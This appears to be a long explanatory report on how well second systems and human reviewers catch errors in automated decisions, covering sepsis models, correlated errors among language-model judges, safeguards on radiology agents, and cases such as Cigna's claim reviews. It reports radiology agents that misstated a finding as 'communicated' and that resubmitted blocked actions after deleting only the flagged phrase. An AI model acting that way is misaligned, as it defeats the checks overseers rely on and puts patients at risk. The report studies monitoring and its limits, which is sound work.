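The problem may have been partly a proxy error. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that Epic had compared the model with outcome labels not based on clinical criteria, and that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order can look accurate in a test but come too late to be useful.

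Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, gradient-boosted trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. They set each alert threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

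| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site, and it typically flagged patients 1.9 to 10.3 hours before they met the criteria for sepsis. But roughly three in four flagged patients, or more, never developed it. Hospitals also still need to test it locally, because the threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

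The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count available, because the model's scores are unreliable in such cases. These patients made up 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

Results also depend on what counts as a correct prediction. The main analysis counted a patient as correctly predicted if any score crossed the threshold before sepsis began, even days earlier. When the researchers judged every score by whether sepsis began within the next four hours, Michigan's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 and the share of correct alerts fell from 13% to 2%. The first method suits a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, but the second is more realistic for a nurse who has to respond to each alert.

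Version 2 may also look better than it is, because the study counts patients as having sepsis only if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert might prompt doctors to do both, which would make the alert more likely to count as correct. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would not count as a missed case. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis after hospitals switched versions, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not test whether the model reduced deaths.

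### Other medical scores in use

Patel and colleagues combined 22 outside studies of Epic's scores, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The figures below for the sepsis score apply to its first version.

| What the score predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
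| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration score performed almost exactly as Epic had reported, so developers' figures are not always inflated. Some of the other gaps may reflect which patients the researchers studied. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients, who are probably more alike than patients in general and therefore harder to rank. In the third, which covered more than 215,000 people aged 65 or over, the AUC was 0.82.

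A score can also work well on average and badly for particular groups. SCORE2, which European doctors use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, is calibrated separately for four regions of Europe, based on the average risk in each. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, from 2025, describes Dutch research in which SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. If half of a region's people had a 5% risk and the other half 10%, a score that gave everyone 7.5% would match the regional average. A doctor who offered treatment only above 8% would treat none of the people at higher risk.

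## Whether a second system catches the first one's errors

A hospital that distrusts its sepsis model could run a second one alongside it and respond when either raises an alert. If each model misses 10% of cases and their errors are independent, the two together will miss 1%. The same reasoning makes it attractive to have one language model review another's replies, or to check a fraud score with a second vendor's software.

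Multiplying the failure rates is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one system on a case doesn't change the chance that the other also makes a mistake on it. The errors of two sepsis models probably aren't independent, because any model that works from patient records will tend to miss patients with faint early signs or few recorded blood tests. The second model may therefore miss far more than 10% of the patients the first one misses.

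### The false-agreement formula

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out a formula for how much this matters. They consider two systems that judge the same claims, and count only the claims that are false. A false agreement occurs when both systems accept the same false claim, so no disagreement appears and nothing is flagged. Its rate is:

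FA = p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

- FA is the share of false claims that both systems accept.
- p₁ is the share of false claims that the first system accepts.
- p₂ is the share of false claims that the second system accepts.
- r is the correlation between their errors. It is zero if the errors are independent and positive if the systems tend to be wrong about the same claims.

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. The second term is the extra overlap from correlation. The square root in the second term is the product of the two systems' standard deviations, which measure how much each one's errors vary from claim to claim.

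Suppose the first system accepts 10% of false claims and the checker accepts 5%. Out of 10,000 false claims, the first system accepts 1,000.

| Correlation (r) | False claims both accept | Rate of false agreement | Share of the first system's errors that the checker stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5% | 95% |
| 0.3 | about 246 | about 2.5% | about 75% |
| 0.69 | 500 | 5% | 50% |

The last row is the upper limit, because the two systems together cannot accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts alone. Even if a vendor accurately reported that its checker accepts 5% of false claims, the buyer would not know whether it stops nearly all of the first system's errors or half of them.

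### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

In the late 1970s, some engineers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities each to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program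 that had already passed several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's software engineering blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed.

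About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they gave different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The faults that did not cause joint failures were more like slips, such as typing the wrong array index. Separate teams therefore seem to protect better against slips than against misunderstandings. Using programmers from two universities did not help, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

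Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it. They had originally written that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still work, only less well than the theory predicted. The critics would also have had difficulty proving that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption for extremely reliable software. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases, a tester would have to run hundreds of millions of cases to confirm that they fail together only once in 100 million.

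*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Its 69 programs came from combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the programming language made almost no difference. Shape of Code counted the joint failures among the Pascal, Python and Rust programs separately and found at least 424 in each group, so nearly all the inputs that caused joint failures did so in every language. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had also used and thought was sound.

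Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million cases, while majority votes among three programs failed an average of 131 times. About two-thirds of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. But if the errors had been independent, trios would have averaged less than one failure.

### Language models share wrong answers

Two accurate language models will agree on most questions because both are right. To exclude that kind of agreement, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models by taking the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. On a set of 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the models matched 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another set they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. Some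 wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would probably also match more often than chance.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had made them. If a company replaces its checker with a better model, a larger share of the checker's remaining errors may therefore be ones the first system also makes.

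Correlated errors also mean that an applicant whom one firm's software wrongly rejects cannot count on another firm's software to correct the mistake. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of that difference is legitimate, because a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere.

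The usual remedy is to choose a checker from a different developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this remedy on pairs drawn from 15 open models in five families. They obtained each model's judgments of claims from five datasets, both from its text and with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With one kind of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind of probe, the correlation was again lower across families, but false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

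The formula explains why. Averaged over all pairs with the first kind of probe, false agreement was 9.1%. Independent errors would have produced 5.4 points and correlation added the other 3.7, so a moderate drop in correlation could remove only about one point. A small loss of accuracy can cancel that gain. Suppose two models from one family each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36. The formula gives false agreement of 9.8%. Replacing one of them with an equally accurate checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, would reduce the rate to 8.2%. If the new checker accepted 26% of false claims, the rate would return to 9.8%.

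False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs of models, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models come from different families. Using the probes instead of the text also cut false agreement, from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate, as their errors were at least as correlated. Gorbett and colleagues studied models judging fixed claims and note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another model's text.

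### Nine judges with about two votes

Adding more models to a panel runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and the most common label counted as correct. He converted the panel into an equivalent number of independent voters with a formula from survey statistics:

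effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r̄]

Here k is the number of judges and r̄ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to only about 2.5.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. An organisation can only identify the best member if it has enough cases with known answers. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

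When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, which were wrong 37% of the time. Sending every split verdict to a person would have covered about 90% of the panel's errors, but the person would have had to read 68% of the items.

Some of these items are ambiguous, and the "correct" label is the one most of the hundred people chose. Ambiguity does not fully explain the result, though, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

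A second system can repeat the first one's errors even when it is a different kind of software. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with two "decision models", which assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers and write no text. The tasks included grading essays and chatbot replies against written criteria. When a decision model called Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

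Because the decision models were much cheaper, Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system that sent only the uncertain cases to a language model. Even with the best possible cutoffs, this system was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the strongest single judge. Part of the overlap in errors may come from the grading criteria. Most of the models gave lower marks than the human raters, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions.

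### Self-review, a fresh session or another model

Few companies will run nine models on every decision. They are more likely to ask the model to check its own work, open a new session of the same model to check it, or pay for one other model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these options on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each one and then planted five errors in it.

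| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same model, same conversation, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |

The F1 score combines the two columns before it and is high only if both are high. The only reviewer that differed significantly from the fresh session was the second pass in the same conversation, which did worse. The experiment therefore gives no firm evidence that a single review by another model is better than a single review by a fresh session of the same model.

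Combining two reviews gave a clearer result. A fresh session plus a GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 errors and missed the other 65, while two fresh sessions found 64. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one.

Song lists enough weaknesses that these numbers deserve little weight on their own:

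- A program matched the reviewers' reports to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. It could credit a report merely for naming the right line.
- A reviewer who found a real error that nobody had planted lost marks for a false alarm.
- The answer key was in Korean, but many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, so the program may have scored them too low.
- The three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them.
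- Song could not verify the same-model records against raw outputs, and excluded one run because its origin was doubtful.

A model that reviews its own work might also favour it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines this self-preference as a judge's tendency to prefer its own outputs to those of other models. The evidence for it is weaker than it first appeared. Earlier experiments counted how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to another model's right one, but Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that a model that could not solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution.

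To separate the two explanations, researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer and asked the judge to choose again. If the judge had been favouring itself, it should have become less likely to pick the wrong answer. On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. On a reading-comprehension test, one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, chose its own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers. Some bias remained in some cases. On one set of everyday requests, Google's Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points more than comparable answers from other models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference after matching texts by how familiar they were to the judge. The effect was clear on coding problems but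 slight on health questions.

Hiding the author's name is an easy precaution against favouritism, but it does not help a reviewer that cannot solve the problem. If an airline's chatbot gives the wrong refund deadline because the model never learned the right one, a fresh session of the same model, with no access to the refund policy, has no better basis for spotting the error.

### Fixed rules and a model checker in radiology

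Fixed rules test a few stated conditions rather than judging the output as a whole, so they can make different mistakes from a language model. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (October 2026), Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, a team of doctors in Berlin, measured what rules and a model checker each contributed. They gave six AI agents simulated hospital paperwork, such as recording whether anyone had told the treating doctor about a finding. Many of the cases included a document with a plausible but misleading statement.

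With only standard system permissions, 19.4% of runs contained a high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect a patient's care. Adding eleven rules that checked each action before it took effect reduced this to 16.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Adding a language model that reviewed whatever the rules allowed reduced it to 13.2%, about a third below the original rate.

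In one run, a CT scan had shown a blood clot in a patient's lungs, but nobody had told the treating doctor. The previous day's X-ray report recorded that its less urgent finding had been passed on by phone. The agent copied that finding into the CT summary as "communicated", which might have led a reader to think somebody had already reported the clot. A rule blocked the entry for citing a report from another examination.

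These rules help much less when a genuine, current document about the right patient is wrong. In another case, a transfer letter named the wrong side for a collapsed lung. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of runs, and equally often in runs with and without a serious error. They had usually read the false statement and treated it as true. The checker had the same documents, and with both safeguards in place, 17.4% of the runs with misleading information still ended in a high-severity error.

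A stronger checker did not help. Eminovic and colleagues replaced the small model they had used, Gemma-4-31B, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents and found no further reduction, though they ran this comparison only once. The choice of agent mattered more than either safeguard. Without the rules or the checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made high-severity errors in 7.3% of its runs and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%, so a hospital using the worst agent might gain more by replacing it than by adding a check. (A Claude model had helped to draft the scenarios, which may have given Claude an advantage.)

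Catching an error also did not always remove it. In 41 of the 170 runs where the safeguards correctly blocked an action, a high-severity error remained at the end. Sometimes the agent deleted only the phrase that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

All of these cases were synthetic, and the overall figures come from an exploratory analysis that pooled the six agents. The results suggest that layered checks can help, but they are weaker evidence of how much the checks would help in a real hospital.

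### Checkers that reject correct work

In the radiology study, only 32% of the actions that the rules and checker blocked would have caused a violation. The agents could revise and resubmit blocked actions, so the needless blocks did not noticeably reduce the number of tasks they completed, but similar blocks in a payment system would delay people's payments.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied what makes a checker reject correct work. Five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one criterion, and the models could always see the customer review that proved the violation. The researchers varied only how the evidence was labelled and how much each recommendation included about its own checking, from nothing to a long account of each step.

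The checkers were more likely to reject a recommendation that came with a long, confident account, though the researchers had suspected that such an account might make the checkers gullible. The checkers caught nearly every bad recommendation at every level of detail. But when the evidence did not name the restaurant it described, they wrongly rejected 39% of the good recommendations with no account and 60% with a detailed one. For the worst model, Qwen3-Next-80B, this rate rose from 58% to 98%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models changed much less.

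About 60% of these wrong rejections included the objection that it was unclear which restaurant a customer review was about. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name eliminated that objection and cut the odds of a wrong rejection by about two-thirds. Many companies could easily do the same. But in three of the five models, wrong rejections still increased with the length of the account. Qwen's confidence did not help identify them, since it averaged 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it rightly accepted one.

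A checker that rejects too much can do more harm than good. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, checkers with the detailed account would stop 7 more bad ones and 105 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. The tradeoff is worse when errors are rare, because nearly everything the checker reviews is correct.

Chen and colleagues used only 19 restaurant tasks, so the exact rates will not carry over to benefits or medicine. The method would, because any organisation can give its checker a batch of decisions known to be correct and count how many it rejects.

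### When a second system helps

A second system is most useful when it has evidence that the first one lacked. The unused sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX would have been a good check because miscalibrating the left sensor had no effect on the right one. A second program that averaged the same annual incomes would have reproduced Robodebt's false debts because it would have made the same assumption. An employer's fortnightly payroll records could have shown that the debts were false.

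A second system can catch a programming error even if it uses the same data as the first. A separate program written from OxRec's published formulas would very probably have exposed the swap between detainees and non-detainees, since another programmer was unlikely to make the same mistake. But it would have reproduced the problems with the Swedish data, because those were part of the method.

The checker also has to be accurate on the cases the first system gets wrong, and its average accuracy is a poor guide to that. A direct test is to collect real errors from appeals and complaints and count how many the checker accepts. If it accepts 50 of 200, it misses about a quarter of errors like those. Planted errors are easier to obtain, but they may be easier to spot than the first system's real ones.

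Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test for organisations that have no cases with known answers. They put two opposite claims to each model separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. A benefit agency could ask both models whether its records show that a claimant was working in a given week, and then whether they show that she was not. The test misses any error that both models make consistently. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test found 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, depending on the dataset.

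Finally, there must be a safe response when the two systems disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between two programs disconnected the automatic control of the slats and flaps, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Stopping someone's housing benefit is not safe in the way that stopping a train usually is, so an agency could keep paying while an employee looks into the disagreement. An airline's chatbot could pass the customer to a member of staff. Either arrangement works only if there are few enough disagreements for staff to examine each one properly.

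## Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

Governments that worry about automated decisions have mostly asked for a human reviewer rather than a second program. A person can phone the claimant, read a letter the software never received, or notice that a result makes no sense. Whether reviewers do this depends on how they work and what their employer lets them see and change.

### Automation bias and justified trust

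Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, leads to two kinds of mistake. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) calls them omission errors, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, where a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. A benefits officer makes an omission error if she pays an obviously suspicious claim because the software didn't flag it. She makes a commission error if she refuses a claim because the software overstated the applicant's income, even though payslips in the file show the correct figure.

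Accepting most outputs is not in itself a sign of bias. Suppose the software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 950 right. An officer who can't tell right decisions from wrong ones, but overrules 10% of them to show that she is paying attention, corrects 5 errors and creates 95 new ones. She would do better to approve everything. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, she improves on the software only if she overrules wrong decisions at more than 19 times the rate at which she overrules right ones (950 ÷ 50). For example, an officer who overrules 60% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones corrects 30 errors and creates 19.

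A reviewer's trust in the software is justified as long as she can still recognise the cases it gets wrong. Once she can't, approving everything may still be her best policy, but her review no longer catches errors.

Expertise doesn't prevent automation bias. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Green cites research on London police officers who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system and judged them correct about three times as often as the matches were actually correct.

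### What a reviewer needs

To work as a check, a reviewer needs:

- enough time to examine the case
- information that could show that the output is wrong
- the competence to interpret that information
- the authority to change the decision
- a judgement of their own, formed before they see the output.

The EDPS paper describes common assumptions about human oversight that fail in practice, several of which take one of these needs for granted. For example, organisations assume that staff who are allowed to override a system are able to do so. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared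 scrutiny from above.

Explanations may not help reviewers spot mistakes. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, participants chose the right treatment less often when they received a wrong antidepressant recommendation with a simple explanation. A system's explanation of its own output is not independent evidence, and a plausible one may discourage reviewers from looking for evidence elsewhere.

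Training is worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians with 20 hours of AI training lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations. Bad training can make matters worse, as when the Dutch probation service told officers that their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss. Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer practise. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) quotes a participant who admitted to being able to "shut [their] brain off" when using AI agents.

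A reviewer's authority depends on what the employer rewards as well as what the rules allow. According to the EDPS, many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without proper review, partly because managers set targets for the number of notices. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

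Reviewers are less likely to anchor on the machine's answer if they form their own judgement first. Green cites evidence that people work better with algorithms when they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Language models can also anchor on a person's answer. In an analysis of 58 cases that Amoei and colleagues cite, a model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48% of the time when it answered after the clinician, and 3% of the time when it answered first. The drawback is that a reviewer who decides every case from scratch saves the organisation little work.

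### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has used a process called PxDx to review claims for common, low-cost tests and treatments. PxDx identifies claims whose diagnosis codes do not meet Cigna's criteria for the test or treatment and sends them to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna and can approve the denial.

Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that speed. Former employees said that the doctors did not see patient records. According to a later lawsuit, doctors rejected claims in batches of hundreds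 or thousands, so they may not have looked at each claim for even a second.

Cigna disputes this account. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It said PxDx was designed to speed up approvals, and that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they signed. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", though it admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

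A reviewing doctor who only repeats the software's comparison of codes with a written policy adds almost nothing. Cigna's best argument is that this comparison takes little time, and a quick denial may well be correct if the policy is sound and the codes are complete. But to catch a mistake, the reviewer would need information that the software lacked. Rucker and colleagues describe a patient, Nick van Terheyden, who had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and a blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay for the $350 test, saying it was not "medically necessary". His medical records would presumably have shown why his doctor ordered it.

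Cigna adds in its filing that its medical directors would overturn a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the care was medically necessary. Those patients get a useful review only if they appeal the denial.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd dismissed only part of the case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He found that three of the six named plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence that it did not use the process on their claims and they had offered no evidence in reply. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms entitling them to the money, according to Courthouse News.

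But Drozd let the other three argue that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Drozd did not accept that a director who merely "pushes the button" would satisfy that promise. At this stage courts assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish how the doctors worked.

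By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. The documents may show how often medical directors refused to sign a denial and how often they approved a wrong one, and either figure would be better evidence of whether they caught errors than the time they spent reviewing.

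### Green's argument against oversight policies

Green surveyed 41 policies and policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He thinks that all three approaches can do harm, for the following reasons:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
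2. People cannot reliably recognise and correct an algorithm's errors.
3. The condition therefore makes a flawed algorithm seem safe without fixing it, so agencies adopt tools that they should have improved or rejected.
4. When the algorithm causes harm, agency leaders and vendors can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

His survey supports the first premise well. For the second, he cites research in which people followed bad advice, rejected good advice, or made decisions worse by overruling algorithms. American judges, for example, often detain defendants whom a risk tool recommends releasing, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a judge who detains more people than the tool recommends may just be more worried about crime than its designers were. That is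 a policy disagreement, not a failure to spot errors. It is harder to defend treating Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score.

In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives were careless, but they had not chosen the system.

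Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider COMPAS scores in sentencing. The court knew about the tool's possible errors and biases, so it required a written list of concerns to accompany the scores and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court "would have imposed the same sentence" without the score.

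Green finds this reasoning contradictory. Using a score is pointless if it may only accompany a sentence the judge would have chosen anyway. If the score is supposed to improve sentencing, it has to change some sentences, and the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to do so.

The court could reply that a score can be one factor among several, tipping a close case without deciding it alone. This reply avoids the contradiction, but it depends on judges giving the score the right weight. Green cites experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk than to other considerations. People often don't notice this, so a judge's assurance that the score made no difference is weak evidence.

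He recommends that agencies justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review and approve the plan before the agency could use the tool.

### Could better support make reviewers effective?

Much of the evidence that reviewers fail comes from people who lacked something they needed, and reviewers may do better with proper support. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Green acknowledges an evaluation that found staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. Even if reviewers stop only a third of the harmful decisions, many people are better off than with no reviewer, as long as few good decisions are delayed.

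Green accepts that better methods could help, but he doubts that they can solve the problem, since judging a prediction can be harder than making one. He draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than people, then ask those people to check that the machine does it properly.

This objection is strong when the reviewer has only the data that the machine used, but weaker when she has other information, for instance from talking to the family. Some organisations also automate to save money even when the software is less accurate than their staff, as with Robodebt.

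Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current oversight of AI agents works badly and want to redesign it. People who must approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments and show reviewers more clearly what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue, and give them work that keeps their skills up. These proposals draw on research into automation and human attention, but the paper does not test whether they work together.

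Green's demand for evidence is compatible with all of this, since an agency could test its redesigned reviews with planted errors.

### Checking a computer-use agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to build a better tool for reviewers and tested whether it helped. They worked with Magentic-UI, an AI agent that operates a web browser and logs its steps with screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company.

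In the first study, participants supervised the agent as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. The log contained the information they needed, but many participants found it long and repetitive.

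The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still produce a wrong answer if the agent carries out one step badly.

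The researchers then built a new interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. In the third study, each participant judged four finished answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
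| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but the difference in accuracy was too small to be meaningful. The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one. The new interface also made people more confident about the errors they missed.

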